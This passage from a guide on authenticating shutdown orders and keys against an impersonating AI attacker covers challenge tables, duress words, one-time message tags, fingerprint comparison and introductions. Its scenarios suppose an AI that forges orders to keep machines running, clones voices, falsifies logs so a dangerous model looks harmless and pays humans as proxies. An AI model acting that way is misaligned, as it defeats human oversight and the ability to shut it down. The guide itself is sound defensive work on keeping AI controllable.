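Making the reply depend on the order does work. With the small table, the director and the operator could reserve rows A to C for shutting down and rows D to F for keeping the machines running. Each of them uses only the rows for the order they have given or heard. In the attack above, the operator has heard an order to keep running, so she again asks for Delta, Alpha. The director has ordered a shutdown, so he answers only challenges from rows A to C. He refuses this one and learns that she has heard a different order. The attacker could ask him for Alpha, Alpha instead, but that answer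 comes from a different cell, so the attacker would still have only a 1 in 26 chance of guessing the reply the operator expects. If the table for the operator's replies is divided in the same way, the attacker cannot get a false confirmation from her either.

The replies for different orders must come from separate random letters. If the restart reply were the shutdown letter moved one place along the alphabet, an attacker who heard the shutdown reply could work out the restart reply.

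The division protects only the details it covers. If the rows distinguish shutting down from keeping on but not hall 2 from hall 3, the attacker can still change the hall. *Protocols* describes the same problem at two banks that require a code calculated from the account number when a customer adds a new payee. The banks use only the last four digits because customers would make more typing errors with longer numbers. Orders with many details need a tag calculated over the whole written message.

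### Duress words

A correct reply shows that the caller has the table, but someone may be forcing him to give it. A duress word is a second code word that means "I am saying this under threat". It should sound as ordinary as the real one so that the person making the threat doesn't notice it. With a table, the caller could signal duress by replying with the letter after the correct one, such as "November" instead of "Mike".

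The receiver of a duress word has the harder part, because she must accept it in a normal voice and pretend to comply. She therefore needs to know in advance what she will actually do. The data-centre operator, for example, might say that the shutdown will take twenty minutes, then alert a second manager in person. She should report any duress reply, even if she suspects that a nervous director read the wrong cell.

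A duress word fails if the attacker knows about the arrangement. In Case 4, someone recruited by the attacker may have attended the meeting where the team agreed on the word, so it is safer for each pair to choose its own. The word also gives no protection if the attacker has deceived the director, because a director who has been deceived has no reason to use it.

### Storing and replacing the secrets

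Code words and tables are better kept on paper than on a phone, where an intruder could copy them without leaving a trace. Nobody should photograph or scan the sheet. A visitor with a camera could still copy it in seconds. Keeping each spare table in a signed and sealed envelope until it is needed makes copying easier to notice.

A fixed expiry date limits how long an unnoticed copy of a table stays useful. If a team changes its table every 30 days, a thief who copies it at a random time can use it for 15 days on average. Changing it too rarely can make the secret almost worthless. *Working Against the Tide* (Wolfe, Schmidt and Thompson, 1970), a declassified history of US communications security in the Vietnam War, describes an air attaché in Laos who sent most of his messages in a code he had invented. He changed it every five weeks, but American analysts testing its security could reconstruct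 each new version within 8 to 10 hours. A random table is much harder to reconstruct than a homemade code, but a stolen copy also stays useful until the next change.

When a table goes missing, its owner has to warn the others without using it to verify the warning, because a thief could use it to send the same warning or cancel the real one. If everyone already holds the next table in a sealed envelope, the owner can use that one instead. If the team still accepted the old table for such warnings, a thief could order them to change tables repeatedly until they ran out and had to meet to hand out more.

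The director may also forget the code word. Writing it down helps, but he may not have the paper with him when he needs it. Any fallback has to be about as strong as the original check, since an attacker will claim to have forgotten the word. A question about his birthday would undo the benefit of the random word. Asking him to go to a colleague who knows him and holds a separate table is slower but safer.

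### Whether people use the checks under pressure

The FBI's alert gives no figures on how often families remember their word or think to ask for it. A recent case reported in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) shows how hard that could be. A man told Deborah Del Mastro that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, who was actually at work the whole time. Del Mastro heard what sounded like her daughter in a panic for a few moments before the voice cut off. The man ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and kept her following instructions for five hours, during which she wired $5,400 to Mexico.

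Arshad also quotes a marketing researcher who recommends a code word. It might have helped, but the scammers gave Del Mastro little chance to ask for one, and a kidnapper can always give an excuse for why the victim cannot come back to the phone. A family would therefore need to agree beforehand that, without the word, they will not pay until they have tried to reach the person another way. ConsumerAffairs, reporting on a Senate hearing at which Del Mastro testified, similarly treats the code word as an extra check alongside calling the relative directly, and warns against accepting urgency as proof.

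The Vietnam history has more systematic evidence, although it concerns soldiers. An army unit listed 73 attempts by Vietnamese communist forces to deceive US Army units by imitating friendly communications between January 1964 and July 1967. At least 23 were partly successful. The deceptions diverted fire onto friendly positions six times, and the United States lost at least eight helicopters because of them. Wolfe and colleagues attribute these successes to American operators, who usually failed to authenticate properly. The list includes only attempts that somebody recognised, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than a third.

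At the Da Nang air base, attackers killed a guard and used his telephone to report, in English, that the far end of the base was under attack. Nobody asked the caller for authentication. The guards rushed to the wrong end, and the raid did about $15 million of damage. A single challenge might have stopped it, unless the dead guard was carrying his challenge-and-reply table.

The check worked better in January 1968, when a man with an apparently Australian accent joined a US battalion's radio network. He used the correct call sign and normal procedures, but he evaded the authentication challenges and claimed to be only 23 metres away. Because of the failed challenge, the battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Henchman, investigated over other communications while his radio operator kept the man talking. He also moved his own orders to other networks in the meantime. There were no Australian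 units in the province, so Henchman directed artillery at the places the man could be transmitting from.

Trained soldiers often skipped a check that takes seconds. Wolfe and colleagues point to one-year tours, which meant that units kept losing the people they had trained, and to commanders who took little interest. Convenience mattered too. Colonel Tom Nicholson, signal officer of the 1st Cavalry Division, said the division changed all its call signs, then changed them back because the confusion hampered operations so much. He also defended keeping the call sign "Dustoff" unchanged. Any soldier in certain areas could use it to summon a medical helicopter, and he believed it saved many lives, even though the enemy may have been listening.

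Nicholson's argument is reasonable for a call from a wounded soldier. A delay can kill the soldier, while a false call usually wastes a flight, though it can also lead a crew into an ambush. A data centre could similarly decide before an emergency which actions need authentication. It might let any staff member pause a suspicious job without authentication, but require two correct replies for a full shutdown or a restart.

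## Authenticating written messages with one-time codes

If an order contains more details than a challenge table can distinguish, it needs an authentication tag calculated from its whole text. For a one-time tag, the two parties share a secret pair of numbers, which they use once and then destroy. The method needs only a pencil, paper and a sheet of random numbers, and its security doesn't depend on how much computing power the attacker has.

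### Tagging a single order

Cryptographers associate this kind of tag with Mark Wegman and Larry Carter, who wrote *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). In *On the design of message-authentication codes*, Bernstein dates an earlier version to 1974.

The director and the operator first agree on a prime number p and a list that gives each possible order a number below p. The prime and the list don't need to be secret. Each person also keeps a copy of a secret sheet like this example, which uses invented numbers.

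| Line | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2318 | 7605 |
| 13 | 4086 | 1159 |
| 14 | 0571 | 8830 |

To send order m, the director takes the next unused line and computes the tag t = a·m + b mod p. Suppose p is 9973 and order 417 means "shut down hall 2". With line 12, the calculation is:

- 2318 × 417 = 966,606
- 966,606 + 7605 = 974,211
- 974,211 mod 9973 = 6830

He sends the line number, the order and the tag as 12, 417, 6830. The operator repeats the calculation with her own copy of line 12 and obeys only if she also gets 6830.

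He can do the last step without long division. Since 10,000 is 27 more than 9973, each 10,000 leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 9973. 974,211 contains 97 ten-thousands, with 4211 left over, and 97 × 27 + 4211 = 6830. If the result is 9973 or more, he repeats the step or subtracts 9973.

### Why computing power does not help a forger

Suppose the attacker intercepts this message and wants to replace it with order 418, "keep all halls running". The attacker can list every pair (a, b) that would have produced the tag 6830, but there are 9,973 of them, one for each possible a. The correct tag for order 418 is 6830 + a, mod p, so finding it means guessing a. The intercepted message leaves all 9,973 values equally likely, so a faster computer would not help.

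The proof requires p to be prime. If the director used 10,000 instead, the attacker could change order 417 to 5417 and keep the same tag. The change would add 5000·a to the calculation, which leaves the remainder unchanged when a is even, so the forgery would succeed half the time. When p is prime, each possible a gives a different tag for the new order.

An attacker who has not yet seen a message also has a 1 in 9,973 chance of success, because they don't know b. Ostrev's *An introduction to the theory of unconditionally secure message authentication* calls this an impersonation attack, and calls replacing a genuine message a substitution attack. It proves that limiting both to odds of 1 in N requires at least N² equally likely keys, provided that the receiver always accepts genuine messages. The sheet has 9,973² possible pairs, which is exactly this minimum.

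These odds apply to each attempt. If the operator lets an attacker try 1,000 different tags on the same line, the attacker has about a 10% chance of finding the right one. She could retire a line after three failures, but then the attacker could use up a 100-line sheet by sending 300 junk messages. A larger prime is a better solution. With 1,000,003, the tag is about two digits longer, and 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of success.

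### Using a line twice

Every tag reveals something about the secret. Gustavus Simmons, who developed a general theory of authentication at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1980s, showed that this is unavoidable. Under his bounds, which Johansson sets out in lecture slides, a scheme can keep impersonation unlikely only if its messages carry information about the key. In the example, one message reduces the possible pairs from over 99 million to 9,973, and a second message on the same line leaves only one.

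Suppose the director gets no answer to order 417, changes his mind and sends order 418, also using line 12. Its tag is 9148. The attacker, who has stopped both messages, subtracts the first tag, 6830, from 9148 and gets 2318, which is a. It then works out b from either message and can tag any order, such as order 419, whose tag is 1493. The operator has received neither of the director's messages, so she has not crossed out line 12 and accepts the forgery.

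The two parties can safely keep the same a if they change b for every message (Bernstein 2026, *Symmetric cryptanalysis*). This reduces the secret numbers needed for 100 messages from 200 to 101. But if the director ever uses the same b twice, he reveals the a that protects the whole sheet. The attacker can then alter any later order and correct its tag to match, but still can't invent an order on an unused line. With separate pairs, the same mistake exposes only one line. Separate pairs therefore seem better for people working under stress, even though they require 99 more numbers.

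### Longer orders

A code list can't foresee every order. For a longer one, the director divides the message into k blocks, each a number below p, and multiplies each block by a different power of a:

t = a·m₁ + a²·m₂ + … + aᵏ·mₖ + b mod p

He doesn't have to calculate the powers separately. He can start with the last block, multiply it by a, add the block before it, multiply by a again, and so on. Suppose the order has three blocks: 417 for a shutdown, 2 for the hall and 315 for a quarter past three. Using line 13, where a is 4086 and b is 1159, he gets:

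1. 315 × 4086 mod 9973 = 573
2. (573 + 2) × 4086 mod 9973 = 5795
3. (5795 + 417) × 4086 mod 9973 = 947
4. 947 + 1159 = 2106, which is the tag

The forger's chance of success rises to at most k/p, or 3 in 9,973 here. A forger who replaces the message and chooses a new tag succeeds only if the difference between the two messages' formulas equals the difference between their tags. This condition is an equation in a whose highest power is at most k. Modulo a prime, such an equation has at most k solutions, so the forgery works for at most k of the 9,973 possible values of a.

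A forger can reach this limit. In Bernstein's version, which uses the prime 1,000,003, one change to a five-block message leaves the tag correct for five of the million possible secrets. Bernstein also shortens the tag to six digits, which raises a forger's maximum chance of success to 15 in a million. Keeping the whole remainder avoids this small increase.

Changing the formula can easily break it. Bernstein warns against multiplying the first block by 1 instead of a, because an attacker could then add 1 to both that block and the tag without knowing any secret. Extra blocks of zeros at the end are also dangerous because they leave the tag unchanged. A fixed form with the same number of blocks for every order prevents this. Each block must also be smaller than p. Modulo 9973, the block 9973 counts as 0, so using every four-digit block requires a larger prime, such as 10,007.

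*More Sophisticated Message Authentication Codes* (2024), an anonymous hobbyist's guide from Cryptography by Hand, describes a method better suited to much longer messages. The blocks are combined in pairs, then the results are combined in pairs until one number is left. Each round uses a new secret number. For 256 blocks and a prime of 1,009, the guide gives the forger's odds as 9 in 1,009, while the formula above guarantees only that they are no higher than 256 in 1,009. This requires 10 secret numbers instead of two, and a lot of arithmetic. The guide's example, a 25-digit message, takes 12 multiplications.

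### Hiding the message as well

The one-time pad is the best-known unbreakable cipher. The sender writes the message as digits, adds a secret random digit to each, and keeps only the last digit of each sum. The receiver subtracts the same secret digits to recover the message. If the secret digits are truly random and never reused, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the content, however powerful their computers, but can still see who wrote to whom, when, and how much.

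But the pad doesn't authenticate the message. Suppose the director encrypts only the time of the shutdown, 0315, using the pad digits 8264.

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Director's time | 0315 |
| Pad | 8264 |
| Encrypted time | 8579 |
| Attacker's altered version | 8179 |
| Time the operator reads | 0915 |

The attacker added 6 to the second digit and dropped the ten from the result, so 5 became 1. The operator now reads a time six hours later. The attacker could not read the original digit or the pad, and only had to know where the hour stood in the message. An attacker who can guess the whole text can subtract it from the encrypted version to get the pad, then encrypt a completely different order of the same length.

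In the lecture *Message Authentication Codes, Authenticated Encryption*, Karpman (2021) says that messages sent over a channel an attacker can alter should never be encrypted without being authenticated, though authentication alone may be fine. To do both, the director encrypts the message first, then calculates a tag over the encrypted digits using secret numbers that he doesn't use for the pad. The operator checks the tag before she decrypts the message.

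Encrypting a message also uses more of the sheet than authenticating it. A 300-digit order takes 300 pad digits to encrypt, but with four-digit secrets its tag takes only eight more. People who have to make and carry their own random numbers can save most of them by encrypting only what has to stay secret.

### Hand ciphers with built-in authentication

A hand cipher encrypts many messages with one short key, so its users don't run out of printed key as they can with a one-time pad, but few hand ciphers authenticate messages. Solitaire, designed by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, uses a deck of cards to produce a stream of letters that the sender adds to the message, so an attacker can alter a letter as easily as with the one-time pad. *The low tech cipher LC4* (ScienceBlogs, 2018) also describes Solitaire as too complicated for longer messages.

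Alan Kaminsky published LC4, also called ElsieFour, in 2017 for people who want to exchange encrypted messages without a computer. The key is an arrangement of 36 characters in a six-by-six grid. After processing each letter, the user shifts a row and a column, and the shifts depend on that letter. If an attacker changes one letter, the rest of the message should decrypt to nonsense. The sender therefore ends the message with an agreed signature, and the receiver rejects any message that doesn't decrypt to end with that signature.

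An accidental error also turns the rest of the message into nonsense, and the user has many chances to make one. There seem to be no published measurements of how long LC4 takes or how often people make mistakes with it. There also seem to be no published successful attacks, but few experts may have tried. Its security depends on nobody finding a pattern in the shifts, whereas the one-time tag has a security proof. Because the attacker may be better at mathematics than any human, LC4 is better kept as a fallback for when the sheets run out.

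### Making and managing the sheets

Dice are a good source of random numbers because nobody can tamper with them remotely. Four rolls of a ten-sided die give a number from 0000 to 9999. If it is 9973 or more, the director repeats all four rolls rather than subtracting 9973, because subtracting would make the smallest numbers more likely. A sheet of 100 lines takes about 800 rolls. A slightly uneven die does limited harm. If one face came up 12% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of guessing a four-digit number would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,800.

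The director should hand over the operator's copy in person. They can first compare the copies digit by digit, away from any phone, because one wrong digit would make a genuine order fail authentication. Each also needs a separate sheet for sending. If they shared one, both might use line 12 at the same moment for different messages, and the attacker could calculate a.

#### Numbers and times

The operator uses the line number to find the right pair. She crosses out each line once she has accepted an order on it, so she can reject a replayed message. If line 14 arrives before line 13, she can still check it. A missing line may mean that the network lost a message or that an attacker is holding it back. If the missing order turns up after the one that replaced it, its tag will still be correct, so she needs a rule that an older order never overrides a newer one.

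An attacker can also hold back the latest order until obeying it would do harm. The director can guard against this by including the date and an expiry time in the blocks that the tag covers. The operator needs a clock that the attacker can't change, such as a wristwatch, because phones and computers usually set their clocks from a network.

#### Arithmetic mistakes

An arithmetic mistake will make a genuine order fail, though it will almost never make a forgery pass. Suppose a tired person gets 2% of multiplications wrong. A three-block tag requires three multiplications each from the director and the operator, so about 11% of genuine orders would fail at the first attempt. If that happens often, the operator may start to accept tags that are nearly right, which would give a forger many more chances.

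An old check catches most slips in multiplication. You add up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left. This gives 5 for 2318 and 3 for 417. Their product is 15, which reduces to 6, so the answer should also reduce to 6, and 966,606 does. The check doesn't catch two swapped digits, so calculating the tag twice is still worthwhile.

When a tag doesn't match, Cryptography by Hand advises the receiver to repeat the calculation and ignore the message if the tag still doesn't match. The operator can then ask for the order again, but she must not say which tag she expected. Suppose an attacker replaces the director's order 417 with order 418 and a random tag. If the operator replies that the tag should have been 9148, the attacker can resend order 418 with that tag.

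The director should use a new line for any correction. If he meant to send order 417 but calculated the tag for 418 by mistake, sending the correct tag from the same line would give the attacker two tags made with the same pair.

#### Destroying used lines

The guide tells both parties to burn the used encryption key and the scratch paper. This matters more for the pad than for the tag, because a thief who finds an old pad page can read any message encrypted with it that an eavesdropper recorded. An old pair (a, b) is of little use once the operator has crossed out its line, unless the same a protects the rest of the sheet. The director should also write on a hard surface, because a notepad keeps an impression of the numbers on the page below.

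### Paper or a computer that never connects

A computer could do this arithmetic instantly and handle much longer orders. Modern software uses the same kind of tag with far larger numbers. libsodium's *One-time authentication* describes one such tag, Poly1305, which needs a new 32-byte key for every message. Bernstein, who designed it, calculates that if an attacker sends 2^64 forgeries of 1,536 bytes each, the chance that the receiver accepts any of them is less than one in a billion. But most programs get these keys by expanding a short secret with a cipher, so their security also depends on nobody breaking the cipher.

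Keeping the computer permanently offline removes the easiest way to attack it, but it may already contain a flaw. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how he could hide one in a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into machine instructions.

1. He changes the compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a second password that only he knows.
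2. He adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever someone compiles a new version of it.
3. He installs this compiler and deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of both programs looks normal, but every new copy of the login program accepts his password. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He added that someone could hide the same kind of flaw in other basic software or in the processor's built-in instructions, where it would be "almost impossible to detect". Compilers have also spread malicious code in practice. jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, a blog post about the lecture, mentions a 2009 case involving the programming tool Delphi.

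A user can partly defend against the compiler attack by compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source code again. If the final output matches the suspect compiler exactly, that compiler is probably clean, unless both compilers contain the same hidden change. The test doesn't detect tampering with the processor.

Even without a network connection, a flawed computer could produce random numbers that look normal but that an attacker can predict, so the attacker would already know every line on the sheet. Bernstein mentions two real failures of this kind. Researchers exploited faulty random-number hardware in smart cards that had passed official security certification, and the US National Security Agency put a backdoor in Dual EC, a random-number generator. Generating the random numbers with dice avoids this risk,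 even if a computer does the rest of the work.

Typing the digits by hand is safer than moving messages on a USB stick, which could carry malicious code into the computer and secrets out. If the machine has no working radio or other connection, a flaw in its arithmetic would mostly produce tags that fail verification. A second person can catch the flaw by working out a few tags on paper.

For short orders, a cheap pocket calculator may be the best compromise. It does the multiplication that people most often get wrong, and it cannot transmit the numbers. A phone's calculator app is just as convenient, but in Case 4 it would reveal a and b to the attacker before the director had sent his order.

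## Verifying people and keys in person

A sheet of secret numbers is useless until both people have a copy, and the safest way to share it is in person. In Case 3, the attacker can imitate anyone on a public network. When the director and operator meet, the director's words and papers don't pass through any equipment, as they would over a remote channel, so the attacker can't alter them, imitate the director or relay challenges between the two.

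### What a meeting proves

If the operator already knows the director, she can recognise him much more reliably in person than on a call. If she has never met him, she learns only that somebody turned up and used his name, which an AI could pay a person to do. In that case, she needs someone she knows to introduce him.

Even if she is sure she is talking to the real director, he may be dishonest, deceived or under threat. If falsified logs have convinced him that a dangerous model is harmless, he will still pass every identity check. She can only ask how he knows what he is telling her and whether anyone has checked it independently.

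An attacker who controls the network can also interfere with the invitation, by sending each person to a different place or cancelling the meeting in the other's name. The two people can avoid this by agreeing on the next date and place before they part, and ignoring any change that arrives without a valid tag.

### Handing over sheets and comparing keys

To exchange code sheets, the director and the operator could proceed as follows:

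1. They leave their phones, watches and laptops in another room, because in Case 4 these may be recording.
2. The director brings two copies of each sheet, and they check one against the other, character by character.
3. They agree on anything the sheet doesn't show, such as its expiry date and the duress reply.
4. They try one challenge and reply, then cross out the cells they used on both copies.
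5. Each takes the spare sheets away in a signed and sealed envelope.

Comparing key fingerprints requires less privacy, because a stranger who sees them can do no harm with them. The messaging app Signal shows each pair of users a "safety number" of 60 digits in 12 blocks, half of it calculated from each person's key. The director and the operator each open their conversation on their own phone. One scans the QR code on the other's screen, and the app shows whether the numbers match. If the camera doesn't work, one reads all 12 blocks aloud while the other checks them against their own screen.

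Checking all 30 of the director's digits is much safer than checking only a block or two. An attacker who generates about 10 billion keys can expect to find one that matches the director's in any two chosen blocks, but matching all 30 digits would take about 10^30 keys, which is far beyond any computer.

EFF's *Key Verification* explains that people have to repeat the comparison when a key changes, for example because one of them has bought a new phone. The two don't have to meet again if they still have a sheet for one-time tags. The director can split his 30 new digits into eight blocks and send them with a tag. With the prime 10,007, a forger's chance of success is at most 8 in 10,007.

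### How well people compare fingerprints

Most users of encrypted apps never compare fingerprints, and those who try often do it unsafely. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, asked 36 pairs of friends, mostly students, to send a credit card number through WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. The pairs had to make sure they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages.

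Twelve pairs received only a general warning about threats, and they found and completed the fingerprint comparison in 14% of attempts. Otherwise, they mostly relied on recognizing a voice or face, or on asking about something they both knew. The remaining 24 pairs first read a few slides explaining that they should compare keys, and their success rate was 79%. They took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the comparison screen and another 7.8 minutes to finish.

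They were less safe than the 79% suggests, because ten pairs using Messenger and seven using WhatsApp sent the key as a text in the same app. An attacker who controls the conversation can replace that text as easily as any other. Viber had the highest success rate, 96%, because it led users into a call where they read the key aloud. That design was reasonable in 2017, but it relies on people recognising each other's voices.

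Prompts can get people to the verification screen. In *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues modified Signal to guide people there, and 90% of participants found it. Comparing the digits at a distance is harder. Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, found that people made mistakes partly because they had to remember digits while switching between two apps on one phone. *SOAP* (2024), a proposal for checking keys through people's other online accounts, cites a study in which educated, technically skilled users were explicitly told to compare safety numbers sent by text message and still missed 40% to 60% of the mismatches.

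People who notice a mismatch can still be fooled if they let the suspect explain it. In *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024), 18 people played a whistleblower who had to send secret files to three journalists over Signal. Trustworthy business cards listed the journalists' correct safety numbers, codes or account names. Every journalist in the chat was an impostor, so the right decision was to send nothing. Participants lost their bonus if they sent the files to anyone.

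Seven of the 18 sent them to at least one impostor. Four of these had seen that a check failed and asked the "journalist" about it. The impostor replied with the safety number of the current chat, which naturally matched the number on the participant's screen, and they accepted it. The experiment may somewhat exaggerate the danger, because participants could not use any other channel, and one of them found it strange that nobody was genuine. Still, a whistleblower or a night operator will often have only one channel and strongly want it to work. It would help to have a firm rule that the conversation ends if the numbers differ, whatever the other person says.

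Apps are starting to do the comparison automatically. Signal's new check is described in The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*. Signal keeps a log that links each phone number or username to a key, and outside auditors sign the entries. The app can then confirm that everyone sees the same key for the director's number. According to Signal, this gives the same assurance as comparing safety numbers, without a meeting.

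Most people now don't check keys at all, so checking the log is an improvement. But the log shows only which key belongs to a number. If an attacker takes over the director's number inside the phone company and registers it again, everyone will consistently see the attacker's key. The operator would receive a notice that the key had changed, but she would receive the same notice if the director had bought a new phone.

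### Codes read aloud by phone

Some encrypted calling systems use short codes instead of long fingerprints. After the two devices agree on a key, each displays a code, often about 20 bits long, and the callers read their codes to each other. If an attacker has set up a separate key with each side, the codes have only about a one in a million chance of matching. This protection depends on the callers recognising each other's voices.

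Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, tested attacks that imitated a speaker's voice rather than breaking the cryptography. The attacker let the real conversation through unchanged and replaced only the seconds in which someone read out a code. One method rearranged recorded digits or words from codes the victim had read on earlier calls. The other converted the attacker's voice into the victim's after training on 50 sentences, about two and a half minutes of speech.

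Thirty participants heard three sentences from a speaker and then judged whether further recordings came from the same person. They spotted a plainly different voice about 80% of the time, but did no better than guessing with the forged codes. They also did badly with genuine recordings made against different background noise, so the short clips were part of the difficulty. Most participants were not native English speakers, and none of them knew the speakers. They also watched a video in which the spoken code didn't match the speaker's lips, and only two of them noticed.

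In *Pour one out for "voice authentication"*, a reply on a mailing list for secure messaging developers, Bonneau (2015) wrote that relying on voices had always been a shaky assumption. *VOICE-ZEUS* (2023) later used simple voice manipulations to attack Zoom's encrypted meetings. Attackers' tools have improved greatly since 2014. The old attack changed a second or two of speech, but an AI with a current voice clone could conduct the entire call as the director, including the small talk before the code. In Case 3, therefore, a code read aloud proves nothing unless the two people are in the same room.

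### Connecting fifty people

Meeting one person is manageable, but an organisation might need 50 people to verify each other. If every pair met separately, that would take 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 meetings. At the 11 minutes that Vaziripour and colleagues measured, each person would spend about nine hours comparing keys, not counting travel.

A single trusted member, or hub, reduces this to 49 meetings. The hub collects everyone's fingerprint and gives each person the full list. However, a dishonest hub can put a false key next to any name. If two hubs each meet everybody and compile their own lists, the number of meetings rises to 97, but members can detect a false key from one hub by comparing the lists.

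A joint session is quicker still, if the group can risk gathering in one place. PGP, an email encryption program released by Phil Zimmermann in 1991, made such key-signing sessions popular among programmers. A typical one works like this:

1. Everyone sends their public key to an organiser, who prints a list of names and fingerprints.
2. Each person brings their own fingerprint on a card, copied from their own device.
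3. At the session, each person reads their card aloud while the others check it against their copies of the list. At 30 seconds each, this takes 25 minutes for 50 people.
4. They stand in two facing rows and check the identity of the person opposite. One person stays in place while all the others move along by one, so everybody has met everybody after 49 rounds.
5. At home, each person signs the keys they have confirmed. A signature here is a public statement that the key belongs to the named person.

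Reading the cards aloud matters because a dishonest organiser could otherwise print different lists for different people.

Software can speed up the session for small groups. In *Sounds Good?*, Putz, Haesler and Hollick (2024) had 45 people exchange keys in 12 groups of two to six, using two systems. SafeSlinger required every member to enter the group's size and pick out a matching three-word phrase. PairSonic, the researchers' own system, verified the exchange by sound while the phones were close together. Typical times were 35.5 seconds with SafeSlinger and 33.5 with PairSonic, too close to say that either was faster. Some participants admitted they had barely compared the phrases because they didn't want to keep the others waiting.

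Both systems also depend on a correct head count, since an attacker's device could otherwise join as an extra member. Neither protects against a phone that is already compromised, which rules them out in Case 4. Results from groups of six also don't show how well 50 people would manage.

The easiest arrangement is to give everyone the same secret. It needs one session and one sheet, but any member can impersonate any other.

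| Arrangement for 50 people | Meetings | Whom one dishonest member can impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair meets | 1,225 | Nobody else |
| One hub | 49 | Anyone, if the dishonest member is the hub |
| Two hubs | 97 | Nobody else, if members compare the two lists |
| Joint session with separate keys | 1 | Nobody else |
| Joint session with one group secret | 1 | Anyone |

A group secret is also harder to keep. If each of the 50 copies has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given month, the chance that at least one is stolen that month is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. After any theft, the group has to replace every copy. A group secret is still useful for low-stakes purposes, such as showing that a caller belongs to the group, but it shouldn't authorise a shutdown.

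### How protesters in Hong Kong admitted members

People under pressure have often reached similar conclusions without any theory. For *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 people who took part in the protests against Hong Kong's extradition bill, which began in 2019. Their groups of five to 30 members planned actions and organised first aid or legal help.

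These groups formed among people who had met on the street and only later connected online. One interviewee said newcomers had to work alongside the group several times before they could join its chat. In the closest groups, every existing member had to meet the newcomer. The process could take weeks or months. Another interviewee belonged to a WhatsApp group of six people who had all met, and to a Telegram group of 26 that included 20 people they had never met face to face. WhatsApp requires people to share phone numbers, so protesters preferred it for circles that didn't need anonymity.

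The groups made exceptions when they needed help. A member would recommend someone, and the others would discuss it briefly and decide. Some interviewees were uneasy about this, and one wanted to meet every candidate in person. Anonymity made recommendations more important, because the protesters had stopped using the Facebook profiles they had relied on to vet each other in 2014.

Weeks of shared risk are better evidence of commitment than a single meeting, and an AI would need a patient human accomplice to provide that evidence. But an undercover officer can also stand on the front line and chant the right slogans, and the interviews can't show how often that happened. The researchers approached more than 60 people to recruit 11 participants, and the most cautious protesters may have refused.

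The groups also planned for what to do if their checks failed. During protests, members tracked each other's locations or expected regular messages. If someone went silent, an administrator removed that person's account and deleted the group's messages from their phone. Deletion works only if the phone is online and carries out the request, so police could prevent it by switching the phone off first. A group that uses paper tables could decide in advance to stop accepting a member's table after the member misses two agreed contacts.

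### Introductions and the web of trust

The Hong Kong exceptions were introductions, in which someone vouches for a person the others have not met. An introduction can also connect the operator to the director when the two can't meet:

1. A colleague who knows both of them visits the director and copies the fingerprint from his device onto a card.
2. She takes the card to the operator and says how long she has known him and when she last saw him in person.
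3. The operator compares the card with the key she received over the network.
4. She sends a random number encrypted with that key, and the director returns it with his signature.

The last step confirms that the key holder can be reached. The second step is easy to neglect. A colleague who has only seen the director on video calls can't vouch for him in Case 3, however sincere she is.

PGP's "web of trust" lets people accept strangers' keys through introducers. If Alice has signed Bob's key and Bob has signed Carol's, Alice can decide to accept Carol's key based on Bob's signature. Under the traditional default rules of GnuPG, a free version of PGP, a key is valid if one fully trusted introducer or three partly trusted ones have signed it, and the chain is no longer than five steps. Users decide how far to trust each introducer, because a person can own a genuine key and still be careless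 about signing others.

A chain of introductions quickly becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each introduction has a 95% chance of being sound (an invented figure), a chain of four has about an 81% chance. Two separate chains of four that lead to the same key are much more reliable, because both would be wrong only about 3% of the time if their errors were independent. An attacker, however, would try to corrupt both chains at once.

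The web of trust never spread far beyond programmers and other specialists. Few people wanted to manage keys or attend signing sessions, and public signatures revealed who had met whom. In 2019 attackers added tens of thousands of junk signatures to the public keys of two well-known PGP developers. Downloading those keys could make a person's PGP software unusable. GnuPG's developers responded by making it ignore, by default, other people's signatures on keys from public servers, which removed the main way strangers had found chains of signatures connecting them. The idea survives in closed communities such as Debian, a volunteer operating system project that asks new developers to have existing ones sign their keys. *DKVE* (2026) proposes another way to validate keys in encrypted messaging without a central authority.

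### Fake identities in a chain

One bad introducer can admit any number of invented people. Häring and colleagues saw a simple version of this in a pilot of their experiment. After accepting one false journalist, two of the nine participants asked that journalist for another journalist's safety number, then trusted contacts they had previously found suspicious.

Requiring two introducers doesn't solve this if new members can introduce others. An attacker who has recruited two members can use them to admit a fake third, and the three can then vouch for as many more as they like. The group could let only its founders introduce people, or draw lots to decide who must meet each newcomer. Suppose the attacker has recruited 5 of 50 members. The attack always succeeds if the attacker chooses the introducers, but if the group draws two at random, the chance that both work for the attacker is 5/50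 × 4/49, or about 0.8%. An honest member drawn this way may never have met the candidate, but can at least confirm that the candidate is a real person.

A patient person can make a false identity look well established. For more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to accept more help, and he eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. In 2024 Jia Tan published two that contained a hidden backdoor. Their digital signatures were valid because the key belonged to whoever was using that name. An engineer found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become half a second slower.

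### Identity documents and personhood credentials

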